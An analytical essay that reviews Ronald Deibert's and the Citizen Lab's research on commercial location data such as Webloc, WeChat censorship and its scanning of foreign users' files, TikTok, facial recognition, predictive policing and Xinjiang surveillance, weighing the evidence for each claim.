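# Ronald Deibert on AI-Enabled Surveillance and Authoritarian Control

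## Deibert's starting point: commercial data collection serves state control

Ronald Deibert is a Canadian political scientist who studies how governments and companies use digital technology to watch and control people. In 2001 he founded the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital spying and censorship, and he still directs it. His views on artificial intelligence grew out of that work. He argues that facial recognition, predictive policing, automated censorship and language models extend forms of surveillance that companies and states already practised, and that both dictatorships and elected governments use them.

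The Lab grew out of a student's paper. The university hired Deibert in 1996, and he spent his first years there on conventional research into information technology and international security. Around 2000, one of his students connected to proxy servers in China, computers that relay a user's traffic, and compared the internet there with the internet in Toronto. In an interview published in June 2026, Deibert told iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation, that he learned from the paper how academics could use technical methods to monitor governments. In his proposal for a lab, he described its purpose as "counterintelligence for civil society", meaning finding out who is spying on journalists, activists and dissidents, who have no counterintelligence agency of their own. The Lab's researchers trace the servers that spyware firms run for their clients and search the logs of phones whose owners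 suspect a hack. They also file freedom of information requests, read company registers and analyse the law. By its own count, the Lab has published more than 180 reports. Named teams write them, sometimes with Deibert among the authors, and in his own essays and interviews he often goes further than the reports do.

### The argument of 2019

In January 2019 Deibert published an article in the *Journal of Democracy* that he later expanded into a book, *Reset*. He begins by saying that social media companies make their money from surveillance. People get a service, usually free, and in return the company records what they do, predicts what might interest them and sells advertisers the chance to reach them. Deibert calls this surveillance capitalism, the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term. Companies always have a reason to collect more data, since any further detail about a person might help them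 target advertisements. He cites Facebook's patent applications as examples. One covers a way to infer whether a user is in a relationship from visits to friends' pages. Another covers using card payments and location to tell advertisers that someone is about to graduate or have a child.

Users accept the bargain without really understanding it. Deibert's best evidence for this is a prank in which a software firm hid an offer of $1,000 at the end of its terms of service. After four months and three thousand downloads, one person had claimed it. Deibert also argues that companies design their products to be addictive, but some of his evidence is weak. He cites a blog post by a company that sells social media software for the claim that ten minutes of social media can raise a bonding hormone by as much as 13 percent. His argument about consent doesn't depend on that claim.

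Deibert then makes two political claims. The first is that platforms earn money by holding attention, so their algorithms promote emotional, divisive and false material, which suits leaders who want citizens confused and cynical. The second is that companies already hold detailed records on a large part of humanity, so a government that wants such records has little reason to build its own system for collecting them. Deibert draws on Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor whose 2013 leaks exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). As Deibert reads the leaks, information from social media companies had become essential to the agency's effort to "collect it all". He grants that democracies put imperfect legal limits on this sharing, while Chinese law obliges companies to hand over user data whenever the authorities demand it.

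### Authoritarian practices in democracies

Deibert can cover both the NSA and the Chinese state in one argument because he borrows an idea from Marlies Glasius, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam. Scholars who compare political systems usually reserve the word "authoritarian" for regimes without free and fair elections. In *Taking off the blinkers*, Glasius (2018) proposed applying it to what people in power do. Glasius defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of actions that sabotages accountability to the people under someone's control, by cutting off their access to information or disabling their voice. The pattern must be sustained, so a single lie does not qualify. Glasius's two examples from elected governments are the Trump administration's repeated allegation that millions of illegal migrants had voted and Hungary's 2010 media law, which gave a party-controlled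 board the power to impose prohibitive fines on broadcasters.

Deibert's wording is looser. He writes that authoritarian practices "aim to control people" and that they spread confusion and prejudice, which makes it harder for the public to hold anyone to account. Mass surveillance seems to fit this description almost automatically, though it may not meet the stricter definition. In *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere*, Glasius and Michaelsen (2018) distinguish two kinds of practice in the NSA case. They call the mass collection of private communications illiberal because it attacked personal autonomy and dignity. They call the secrecy and disinformation around it authoritarian because these kept citizens from holding the agency to account. They add that illiberal practices can also threaten democracy if they go on long enough. By this distinction, a police force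 that buys location data invades people's privacy, and Deibert's term "authoritarian" fits when the force also hides the purchase from courts and voters.

Deibert's phrase "aim to control people" is also open to an objection about intention. Pearson (2024), in *Defining Digital Authoritarianism*, rejects definitions that presuppose a repressive agent who deliberately exploits the technology. Advertising companies, for example, collect data to sell advertisements, whatever a government later does with the data.

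### From an app to a police search

Advertising intelligence, or ADINT, means tracking and profiling people by using the location and device data that apps pass to the advertising market. Deibert has said it is what keeps him up at night.

Commercial data collection starts on the phone, where developers commonly fill their apps' advertising space using ready-made code from advertising companies, called software development kits (SDKs). When a user gives an app access to the phone's location, the advertising code gets access too, because the phone has no separate permission for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, reviewed the developer instructions for dozens of these kits in 2026 and singled out four that collect location by default. One of the companies, InMobi, told developers that advertising slots with location attached typically earn more. EFF also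 intercepted the traffic from two Android apps, a QR-code scanner and a speedometer, with more than 60 million downloads between them. Both sent precise coordinates to the advertising company BidMachine without notifying the user, although BidMachine had said in its published guidance that it did not collect precise location. BidMachine corrected the guidance after EFF wrote to it, and replied that app publishers are responsible for obtaining consent.

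The record typically holds an advertising ID (a code that identifies the phone), a time, coordinates, the app in use and the phone's model and language. When an app has ad space to fill, an exchange then auctions the space in under a second and sends the record to dozens or hundreds of potential bidders, a process called real-time bidding. Firms can keep the record even if they don't win the auction, as the head of an advertising watchdog explains in *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, a 2026 report by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). Surveillance firms either take part in the auctions or buy from data brokers, some of which get their data directly from code inside apps. The surveillance firms use the advertising ID to link records from the same phone, and Deibert says they add whatever they can find about the person on the open internet.

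An agency that buys access can search by place. The investigator draws a boundary on a map, picks a period and gets a list of the phones that were inside it, or draws two boundaries to find the phones that were in both. A phone's location at night usually reveals its owner's home address, and its location by day reveals a workplace. Together, these are usually enough to identify the owner. CPJ reports that journalists at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* did this with a free sample from a US broker, covering about a million devices over two weeks, and found a colleague in it.

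### The Webloc investigation

Much of what the public knows about one such tool comes from Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by Wolfie Christl, Astrid Perry, Luis Fernando Garcia, Siena Anstis and Deibert. Webloc is a location-search product that the Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced in 2020 and that the US firm Penlink has sold since the two companies merged in 2023. The researchers investigated it from the outside, using contracts, procurement records, company registers and a leaked proposal that a Mexican reseller wrote in 2021 for the police of El Salvador. They also mapped the company's servers and sent 96 freedom of information requests to European police forces and ministries and to EU bodies.

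The reseller's 2021 sales claim was that Webloc drew on 500 million devices worldwide. The Citizen Lab team could not establish how many devices the product covers now or where its data come from. According to other documents, Webloc offered updates every four to 24 hours and three years of past movements.

The list of customers is better supported, because it comes largely from purchase records. It includes the US Navy's intelligence office, US immigration enforcement, the police departments of Los Angeles, Dallas and Elk Grove, California, and the national police of El Salvador. The team and the Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi, who relied on internal documents and anonymous sources, also identified Hungarian domestic intelligence as a user since at least 2022, the first confirmed case in Europe. Hungary's latest order, in March 2026, covered six Webloc licences and almost two dozen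 for CoAnalyst, a Penlink product that uses generative AI.

Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought Webloc and its parent product Tangles, which searches social media, for sex-trafficking investigations. In an internal report, they described also using the software to investigate a series of burglaries and thefts, including cigarette thefts. They searched for phones that had been near the scenes and found that the same identifiers returned to one apartment after each crime. They also used the software to monitor protests when presidential candidates came to town. Even when such a search helps catch a burglar, it is troubling because it takes in everyone who happened to be nearby. Agencies often make these searches without a warrant, which critics in the United States regard as a way around the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

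The requests turned up no confirmed users in Europe. Of 44 British police forces, five said they held nothing on Webloc and 39 would neither confirm nor deny. Europol, the EU's police agency, acknowledged having relevant documents but refused to release them. The Citizen Lab researchers suspect that some of these refusals conceal a purchase, since the British Home Office denied having the products of five rival vendors but would not answer about Webloc's vendor. That is a fair reason to keep asking, but it is not proof. These refusals still matter under Glasius's definition, because voters cannot judge a tool that officials will not discuss. In Texas, where nearly 20 sheriffs' offices had log-ins for Tangles, reporters asked 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration attorneys about it, and nobody could point to a court record that mentioned it.

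Penlink disputes the report. Before publication, Penlink (2026) told the researchers that they had relied on inaccurate information or misunderstood its business. It said that Webloc contains only location data with device identifiers, and no data on age, gender or interests. It also said that it complies with US state privacy laws, lets US users opt out of the sale of their data and has registered as a data broker. In a statement to the Committee to Protect Journalists that July, Penlink (2026) said that it vets customers outside the United States and refuses those with a history of disregard for civil liberties.

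The reported sale to Hungary is hard to reconcile with the claim about vetting. The researchers could not check Penlink's answer about what the product contains, though they cite a 2025 Penlink document that advertises "demographic insights". The company's main defence is that its suppliers obtain users' consent to share their location. The two apps that EFF tested show how little such consent can mean, although nobody has connected either app to Penlink. In a case against another broker, which had sold location data to government agencies, the US Federal Trade Commission determined that consumers had not actually consented. Deibert's point about unread terms of service therefore has legal consequences. If people do not understand what they are agreeing to, the data trade loses one of its two main justifications, the other being that the data are anonymous.

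### Why Deibert expects a shift away from hacking

Deibert thinks governments will rely more on such data and less on mercenary spyware, which is phone-hacking software sold by private firms. Phone makers have improved their security, and the Lab and other groups have become better at detecting infections. Advertising data leave nothing on the phone for an investigator to find. Deibert described a government's reasoning to iMEdD this way: "Why would I hack a phone, when I can go over here?" He said he would bet that Greek agencies already use the technology, but he presented this as a guess.

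The incentive is real, but the two tools provide different information. Spyware can give access to nearly everything on a phone, including messages, while location records show where the phone was and which other phones were near it. The Lab's cases suggest that governments want both. El Salvador's police had Webloc in 2021, and the Lab confirmed that the phones of at least 22 staff members of the news outlet *El Faro* were infected with Pegasus spyware in 2020 and 2021. Hungary also bought Pegasus.

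Purchased data can also be of poor quality. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has covered the trade for years, told CPJ that the data sometimes need cleaning up before use. The Citizen Lab team argues that it makes no difference if 90% of the data are flawed, so long as the target's identifier is in the set. That argument is persuasive for following a known phone, but much less so for a search that starts from a place, because a wrong coordinate can make a bystander a suspect.

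### Whether the business model causes authoritarian rule

Purchase records are good evidence that states use commercial data, but Deibert also makes a larger claim about causes. In 2019 he wrote that social media may be one of the main reasons authoritarian practices are spreading. In 2026 he told iMEdD that social media's business model is a major factor in the decline of checks and balances, in a feedback loop that is hard to escape as it deepens.

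The Webloc cases do not establish that. The customers include the district attorneys of Queens and the Bronx, and nobody has shown that the purchase made those offices less accountable in general. In Hungary, the data went to a government that had already found other ways to weaken its critics. It passed its media law in 2010, twelve years before the earliest confirmed use of Webloc there.

Deibert cites research of uneven relevance on the influence of content. The Oxford Internet Institute counted 48 countries in which at least one government agency or party was using social media to shape public opinion, but this doesn't tell us how many succeeded. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of more than 689,000 users, and those who saw less positive material then posted less of it themselves. A platform can evidently shift the mood of what people write, but changing how a country is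 governed is a much larger effect. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied an outcome closer to politics. They compared otherwise similar German municipalities and found that violence against refugees tended to be more common where Facebook use was higher. Even if Facebook caused the whole difference, the outcome was hate crime by private citizens, and Germany's elections and courts kept working.

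None of this rules out the larger claim. Testing it would require comparing how courts, the press and elections fared in places that adopted social media earlier and later. It would also require separating cause from effect in the loop Deibert describes, since governments already weakening those institutions have their own reasons to exploit the platforms. The case for restricting the data trade does not depend on the answer. A ban on selling location data to the police would protect the people in Webloc's records even if social media had no effect on their form of government.

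## Automated censorship and surveillance in WeChat and other Chinese apps

The Chinese government makes internet companies censor their own users. They are legally responsible for what people post on their services and must pay for the staff and software that control it. Regulators can fine companies that fail to control posts, or revoke their licences. In April 2018, China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the four most popular news apps for several weeks, according to Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018). MyJoyOnline reported that the regulator had earlier imposed maximum penalties on Baidu, Weibo and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, for failing to censor properly. Companies must also store their logs for at least six months to help the police, according to an article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website.

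The rules on what to censor are vague. A government document from 2010 prohibits "disrupting social order and stability" and "damaging state honor and interests" without defining either. Officials may send companies general directives at sensitive moments, but Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020) found no central list of banned words. Each company has to guess, and it is safer to block too much than too little. During the Communist Party congress of 2017, WeChat blocked even neutral references to official policy. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, it blocked messages that mentioned both the virus and the US Centers for Disease Control.

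### How a message disappears

WeChat censors messages on Tencent's servers, which check the text of each message against a list of banned keywords and deliver it only if nothing matches. The sender of a blocked message still sees it in the chat, but the recipient doesn't, and neither gets a notice. Earlier versions of WeChat told the sender that local laws had prevented delivery, but that warning was gone by June 2016.

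Many entries on the list are combinations of terms. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), Citizen Lab researchers sent 26,821 keywords from other Chinese apps through WeChat's group chats. One message said that the writer was a student, had a birthday on June 4 and was reading a book about democracy movements. WeChat blocked it because "six four" (the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre), "student" and "democracy movement" form a banned combination. Each term got through when sent alone. Combinations let the company target a subject without blocking every mention of students, but as this example shows, they also block messages about other subjects.

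WeChat applies this censorship only to users who first registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, and continues to do so if they move abroad or link the account to a foreign number. The researchers called this "one app, two systems". When asked about the findings, Tencent told AFP (2016) that it "respects and complies to local laws and regulations" in the countries where it operates.

The list is on Tencent's servers, so outsiders can discover only the words they think to test. The list also changes. In June 2016 WeChat blocked the name of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, in one-to-one chats, but when the researchers repeated the test in August, the name went through. The reports can therefore establish that WeChat censored a particular phrase on a particular day, but not how much it censors overall.

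### How WeChat checks pictures

A keyword filter cannot detect a banned slogan in a photograph, so WeChat examines pictures in two ways. It uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from an image, then checks that text for banned keywords. It also checks whether the whole picture closely resembles any on a list of banned images. In 2018 the researchers studied both methods on Moments, a feature similar to Facebook's timeline, where a banned picture typically stayed up for five to 30 seconds before WeChat hid it from other users in China.

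That is too slow for a chat, where people expect a picture to arrive immediately. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) found that WeChat solved the problem with file hashes. A file hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Exact copies of a file have the same hash, but changing even one byte produces a completely different one. Calculating a hash and looking it up in a list both take very little time.

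When a picture reached the server, WeChat calculated its hash and looked for it in an index of banned files. If it found the hash, it blocked the picture. Otherwise, it delivered the picture and queued a copy for the two slower checks. If either check found something sensitive, WeChat added the hash to the index and blocked the same file the next time anyone sent it.

WeChat censored images more strictly where more people could see them. Of 111 banned images that the researchers tested in November 2018, it blocked 36 in one-to-one chats and 109 in group chats. Most of the censored images in the wider study were political. Some criticised the government, and others concerned news events such as the arrest in Canada of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei.

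### The test on accounts outside China

An estimated 100 million people used WeChat outside China in 2020. Someone asked the Citizen Lab whether these users were safe from political surveillance if they talked only to one another. The researchers said they thought so, because WeChat did not censor these conversations, but then wondered how anyone could check. A tester can detect censorship when a message fails to arrive, but messages under surveillance can still arrive as normal.

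Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) describes how the team used the hash index to test whether WeChat analysed files sent between foreign accounts. Jeffrey Knockel, a computer scientist and the report's lead author, had also worked on the two picture studies. The team knew that WeChat used the index to censor accounts registered in China, so they could create a new file, send it only between foreign accounts and then send it to a Chinese account. If WeChat blocked the file immediately, its hash was already in the index, and WeChat could only have got the hash by analysing the file in the foreign conversation.

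The researchers set up two group chats. One had three accounts with Canadian phone numbers, and the other had two Canadian accounts and one with a mainland Chinese number. They prepared a Word document that named Falun Gong and a cartoon in memory of Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died a political prisoner in 2017. They added random characters to each copy of the document and random data to each copy of the cartoon, so that every copy had a hash new to WeChat but the same sensitive content.

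The researchers ran the main tests on three days in November and December 2019, and another in January 2020. The table gives the number of files WeChat blocked as soon as they sent them to the chat with the Chinese account.

| File | After a first sending between foreign accounts | Without a first sending |
|---|---|---|
| New sensitive documents | 3 of 3 | 0 of at least 100 |
| New sensitive images | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
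| Harmless images with the hash of a sensitive one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The document result is easy to interpret because WeChat had never blocked a new document the first time it was sent. The image result is harder to interpret because, by late 2019, WeChat had become fast enough to catch most new images immediately. The researchers therefore needed to show that first sending an image between foreign accounts affected whether it was later blocked. Doing so raised the number of blocked images from 49 to 60. If the first sending had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

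The third test did not need statistics. WeChat used MD5, a hash method from 1991 with a known flaw that lets someone with enough computing time make two different files with the same hash. The researchers made 20 such pairs, each with one sensitive and one harmless picture. They sent the sensitive pictures between foreign accounts and, a minute later, sent the harmless ones to the chat with the Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 20 harmless pictures. Nothing in them would have triggered censorship, so WeChat must have taken the hashes from the foreign conversation.

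Recalling a message did not undo this. WeChat lets users recall a message within two minutes, and its support pages advised users in the European Union to remove personal information that way. The researchers sent a sensitive document between foreign accounts, recalled it immediately and tested it on a Chinese account an hour later. WeChat blocked it in all five attempts with Canadian accounts and in all five with a Belgian one.

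These results are strong evidence that WeChat analysed pictures and documents from foreign accounts and used them to censor people in China. With this method, the researchers could not determine whether WeChat did the same with ordinary text messages, when the practice began, or whether it continued between the days of testing. They found no censorship between foreign accounts, and no evidence that Tencent gave these users' messages to the Chinese government or that the government had ordered the surveillance.

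The researchers offered three possible reasons why Tencent scanned foreign users' messages. Tencent may have needed examples of banned material from abroad because people in China have trouble sending it. It may have found it simpler to build one system that scans everyone. Or the scanning may have been a by-product of a filter for other material, such as terrorist content. The effect is the same for a user whose cartoon ends up in the index, but only the first explanation means that Tencent set out to use foreigners' messages for political censorship.

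### What Tencent said

The team wrote to WeChat's international data protection office in January 2020 with eight questions, and sent a reminder in February. According to the report, the office never acknowledged the letter, although Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020) says WeChat had confirmed receiving the questions. One researcher also used Canadian privacy law to request the data Tencent held about a test account. Staff helped the researcher use an export tool, which produced account details and a contact list but nothing about hashes. The staff did not answer the follow-up questions.

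The day after publication, Tencent said that "all content shared among international users of WeChat is private" and that its policies complied with the law wherever it operated. This does not answer the finding, because a company can keep a picture from other people and still scan it automatically. Tencent also did not explain how the harmless pictures came to be blocked. WeChat's international terms allowed the company to review content and use it to improve its services, but they contained no notice that users' files might help censor somebody else.

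### What Deibert concludes, and how much of it is AI

Deibert, a co-author of the report, gave his own conclusions that week in *We Chat users outside China face surveillance while training censorship algorithms*, an opinion article republished by the website Almendron. He wrote that by using WeChat "you are actually helping the company improve its censorship and surveillance system". As far as he knew, no other platform monitored one politically defined group of users to censor another. He called for privacy regulators to investigate and suggested that app stores might remove WeChat and governments might ban it.

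The tests support his main point, but he makes the technology sound more advanced than it was. He wrote that foreign users' files "train the algorithms" and help engineers "beef up" those algorithms, and the report also uses the word "train". In AI, training means adjusting a model so that it handles new examples better. The experiments showed WeChat adding fingerprints to a list, each of which let it recognise one more file. They gave no sign that the software got better at judging new pictures.

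WeChat uses OCR, a form of AI that developers have to train to recognise characters, to extract text from images, then checks that text against a list of keywords. It also compares images visually. The researchers concluded in 2018 that this comparison looked for a resemblance to pictures already on a list and did not use machine learning to work out what a picture showed. Somebody had to decide which pictures went on that list.

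The censorship is still serious, because a list can silence a billion people if every message passes through it. WeChat's censorship also fits Glasius's strict definition of an authoritarian practice better than the purchase of location data does. It cuts people off from information over a long period and hides this from them, which makes it difficult to object. But these studies only weakly support the idea that advances in AI were driving the change. According to a state newspaper that the researchers cite, Chinese companies were hiring more human censors in 2018 as well as developing AI tools. Tencent may have replaced much of its system since the tests ended in 2020.

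The studies also complicate Deibert's argument about surveillance capitalism. Advertising revenue helps explain why so much personal data exists, but companies such as Tencent use it for political censorship because the law requires them to and the state will punish them if they don't. A foreign company would face the same demand. Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, later worked on a censored version called Dragonfly, and told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project.

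### From filters to language models

Since August 2023, China has held companies responsible for what their chatbots write and required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A company can comply by putting a filter around the model or by changing the model itself, and the Chinese company DeepSeek appears to have done both. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, users saw the app begin to answer a sensitive question and then replace the text with an apology, as a separate filter would. People who ran the model on their own computers also got refusals and official positions on some subjects, which must have come from the model's training because DeepSeek's servers were not involved.

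WeChat uses its hash index to block messages that people have already written, so a tester can compare what one person sent with what the other received. A model trained in this way can leave something out of an answer, or give only the government's account of it, and the user has no original to compare the answer with.

Censorship might also affect models whose developers never intended it. Language models learn from large collections of text, which may lack posts that platforms have deleted. A company outside China that trains a model on Chinese websites could therefore reproduce some of the gaps. Researchers can look for this by asking a model the same question in the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Different answers would not be enough to prove that censorship was the cause, since people in those places also write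 different things when nobody censors them.

### TikTok and Douyin

The Citizen Lab's study of TikTok is a good reason to check each Chinese company's app separately, rather than assume from WeChat that they all censor users abroad or send their data to Beijing. The Chinese company ByteDance developed both TikTok and its Chinese-market counterpart, Douyin. In *TikTok vs Douyin*, Lin (2021) compared the Android versions of the two apps by reading their code, intercepting their traffic and running automated searches. Deibert supervised the project.

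Lin searched TikTok for 5,420 keyword combinations that WeChat had censored, most of them about Chinese politics or the pandemic. Lin captured 4,685 responses and found no sign of political censorship in them. Douyin blocked automated searches much sooner, so Lin obtained only 392 responses, but 158 of those were restricted. Douyin could also download and run new code without telling the user, a feature that Lin did not find in TikTok.

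The search for deleted posts was inconclusive. Lin's program collected 28,051 TikTok posts under selected hashtags in March and April 2020 and kept checking whether they were still available. By the end, 279 had disappeared. At least 16 of these criticised the Chinese government or showed China in a bad light, but for most of them Lin found similar posts that were still up. Users may have deleted the missing posts themselves. The program also collected only popular posts, and it could not detect whether TikTok was showing some posts to fewer people.

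Lin found that TikTok collected about as much data as Facebook. TikTok also shared much of its code with Douyin and contained dormant parts written for that app. Lin worried that ByteDance might be able to switch those parts on remotely, because its servers could change some of TikTok's settings, but found no evidence that it had.

In March 2023 Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's chief executive, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in written testimony that the study had found "no overt data transmission by TikTok to the Chinese government" and no contact with servers in China (The Washington Times, 2023). Deibert objected the night before the hearing, saying the analysis had been "explicit about having no visibility into what happened to user data" after it reached TikTok's servers. In *My statement on TikTok’s continuing references to Citizen Lab research* (Deibert, 2023), he complained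 that the company kept treating the work as "somehow exculpatory" when it had found TikTok to be "a vacuum cleaner of personal data", much like other social media apps.

Chew's sentence was accurate and closely followed a question-and-answer page from Citizen Lab (2021), but it left out the page's qualification that servers elsewhere could have passed the data to China afterwards. Deibert was right to object to that omission. However, the same page says that TikTok's "program features and code do not pose a threat to national security", which is more reassuring than anything in his statement. TikTok was entitled to cite the study as evidence about the app, but not about what ByteDance's employees could do with the data.

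Evidence on that second question came from inside the company, and nobody could have found it by examining the app on a phone. BuzzFeed obtained recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, which indicated that engineers in China had access to US users' data between September 2021 and January 2022. In December 2022 ByteDance said it had fired four employees who had looked at journalists' data while trying to trace a leak.

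## Facial recognition and predictive policing, and the limits Deibert proposes

In *Reset* (2020), Deibert argues that police have acquired tools far stronger than the laws meant to control them. In the Munk School's *In Conversation with Ron Deibert* (2020), he described this as "21st-century superpower policing alongside 20th- and 19th-century safeguards". His criticism covers democracies as well as dictatorships. *Rebooting Democracy*, Diamond's (2021) review of the book, quotes him as saying that their police forces are "subjecting masses of otherwise innocent people to wholesale dragnet surveillance".

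The older safeguards depend on police suspecting somebody before they search. To enter a house, for example, an officer has to give a judge reasons for suspecting the people in it. With the newer tools, police can search records on a whole population to find suspects, and a warrant for one house is a poor model for controlling such searches.

### How the tools work

A face search starts with a photograph, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. Facial recognition software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for other faces in a database, and returns the closest matches. Police can set a threshold for how close a match must be. Lowering it finds more real matches but also produces more false ones. If the person isn't in the database, the closest match is a stranger who looks similar, and a bigger database contains more such strangers.

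Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Citizen Lab's *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), which the lawyers Robertson, Khoo and Song wrote jointly with the University of Toronto's International Human Rights Program, describes both kinds. In 2017, Vancouver's police adopted GeoDASH, a system that forecast break-ins from the type, place, date and time of past crimes. Once a day, it produced six forecasts for every two-hour period of the next 24 hours, each covering an area 100 or 500 metres square. Officers in marked cars then patrolled those areas.

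From 2012, Chicago's police kept a list that scored people from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being involved in a shooting, as either the shooter or the victim. A high score could mean that someone needed protection or that officers should watch them, and officers couldn't tell which from the score alone. The inputs reportedly included criminal history, parole status and police notes about gang membership. The department dropped the list in January 2020, partly because the model was unreliable.

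Data fusion means joining records from separate sources into one searchable profile of a person. Calgary's police bought software for this from the US company Palantir in 2012 for $1.4 million. An officer could search for a person and see links to other people, vehicles, properties and police reports. According to a draft privacy assessment from 2014, the system stored the physical characteristics and relationships of everyone who dealt with the police, including victims and witnesses, as well as suspects' religious affiliation. The police exported these links to another program that ranked the most central people in a network. This analysis does not forecast crimes, but, as the draft assessment acknowledged, it can make an innocent person look like a gang associate.

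### How a forecast can confirm itself

Robertson and colleagues worry that forecasts based on police records will repeat past discrimination. In a hypothetical example, two districts have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded offences in one and 40 in the other. The police have ten patrols, and each records five offences in either district.

| | Northside | Southside | Northside's share |
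|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After patrols split 6 to 4 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| After patrols split 8 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 67% |

If the police divide patrols in proportion to the records, Northside keeps its 60% share indefinitely, and the new data never show that the districts are equal. If they favour the higher-ranked district more heavily, the imbalance grows, and repeating the 8 to 2 split would push Northside's share towards 80%. A commander could conclude from these figures that the forecast had been right.

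The example depends on the assumption that police find crime wherever they look for it. This is plausible for drug possession, which officers mostly discover by stopping people, but less so for burglary, which victims report whether or not a patrol is nearby. Vancouver's police used this difference to weaken the loop by forecasting only break-ins and leaving out any that officers had discovered themselves. About 90% of the city's property-crime data came from the public anyway.

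They also excluded the Downtown Eastside because they were concerned about over-policing there. If the software flagged a location in that neighbourhood, the system replaced it with the next-highest-risk location elsewhere. Officers could not use a forecast as grounds for stopping someone. The police said they found no other neighbourhood over-represented in the forecasts, but they were reviewing their own work. They also tried to measure whether officers stopped more people inside the forecast areas, but there were too few stops to tell.

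In Citizen Lab's summary of the report, the authors conclude that unbiased and reliable inferences from historic police data are "in all likelihood, impossible". This conclusion seems too strong for a burglary forecast based on victims' reports, although some communities may be less willing to call the police. It is much more convincing for a score based on arrests or an officer's guess about gang membership.

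### Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use a data-fusion system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor the region's people, including 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The best technical account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The organisation obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform and hired Cure53, a German security company, to reverse engineer it. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the central servers, so they could see what the app told officials to collect and investigate, but not everything the platform did with that information.

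Officials used the app to record details such as a person's blood type, height and car colour, and linked them to a national identity number. The platform also drew on checkpoints and cameras, some with facial recognition. It flagged people who used too much electricity, left their registered area without permission or used a phone registered to someone else. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treated "not socializing with neighbors" as a warning sign. It then sent officers to question the people flagged and report back.

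The Chinese government says it uses such surveillance to fight terrorism, and the region has had violent attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. But Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the system flagged had no clear connection with terrorism.

The *China Cables*, official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, include a bulletin covering one week of June 2017 in southern Xinjiang. It reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious and that the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the detention camps. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

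Much of the platform appeared to run on simple rules, such as sending an officer to investigate if the driver of a car was not its registered owner. Automated policing has done the most documented harm in this region, where it depended on records on everyone, a great many officials to act on them and the lack of anyone with the power to stop the detentions, more than on sophisticated software. That fits Deibert's argument about missing restraints better than any argument about the power of AI. A more accurate system would not have solved the problem, because the rules singled out people who had done nothing wrong even when they worked as designed.

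### Canada

Working under Deibert's supervision, Robertson and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 24 police forces, ministries and federal bodies in November 2018. They also interviewed nine people, four of them from law enforcement, and read procurement notices, police board minutes and press reports. Some agencies claimed legal privilege, others asked for high fees, and several requests were still unanswered when the report came out.

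Only police in Vancouver and Saskatoon confirmed that they were using or developing predictive tools. Saskatoon's laboratory was building a model to identify children at risk of going missing, which it planned to share with social services. It intended to move on to violent and repeat offenders. Police in Toronto and Calgary had bought software capable of prediction but told the researchers they weren't using it that way. The body meant to oversee Calgary's Palantir system was not operating.

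Deibert told a parliamentary subcommittee in March 2026 that research by the Lab and others had shown that predictive policing can entrench racial bias. The Canadian report supports this as a possibility. It documented bias in police data and explained how software might reproduce it, but did not measure whether a Canadian forecast had led police to send more officers to a particular racial group.

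Facial recognition was already more common, and police had been less open about it. Clearview AI, a US company, had copied billions of photographs from websites and sold police the ability to search them. In a column for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, Khoo listed nine local and regional forces, including Toronto's and Calgary's, that admitted in early 2020 to having used or tested it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, did too. They admitted it only when reporters asked, after an article in the *New York Times*.

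Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020. In February 2021, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts concluded that the company had broken the law by collecting people's faces without consent. That June, the federal commissioner found that the RCMP had also broken the law by using the service and could not account for most of its searches. These findings did not end police use of facial recognition. In December 2025, Edmonton's police began testing body cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, and unlike in 2020, the force announced the trial.

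### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Deibert's harshest account of a democracy concerns US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, his written testimony to the Canadian subcommittee, Deibert (2026) says the Trump administration allocated $85 billion to the agency and that "a sizable proportion" went on surveillance equipment, including spyware, advertising intelligence, facial recognition and data fusion.

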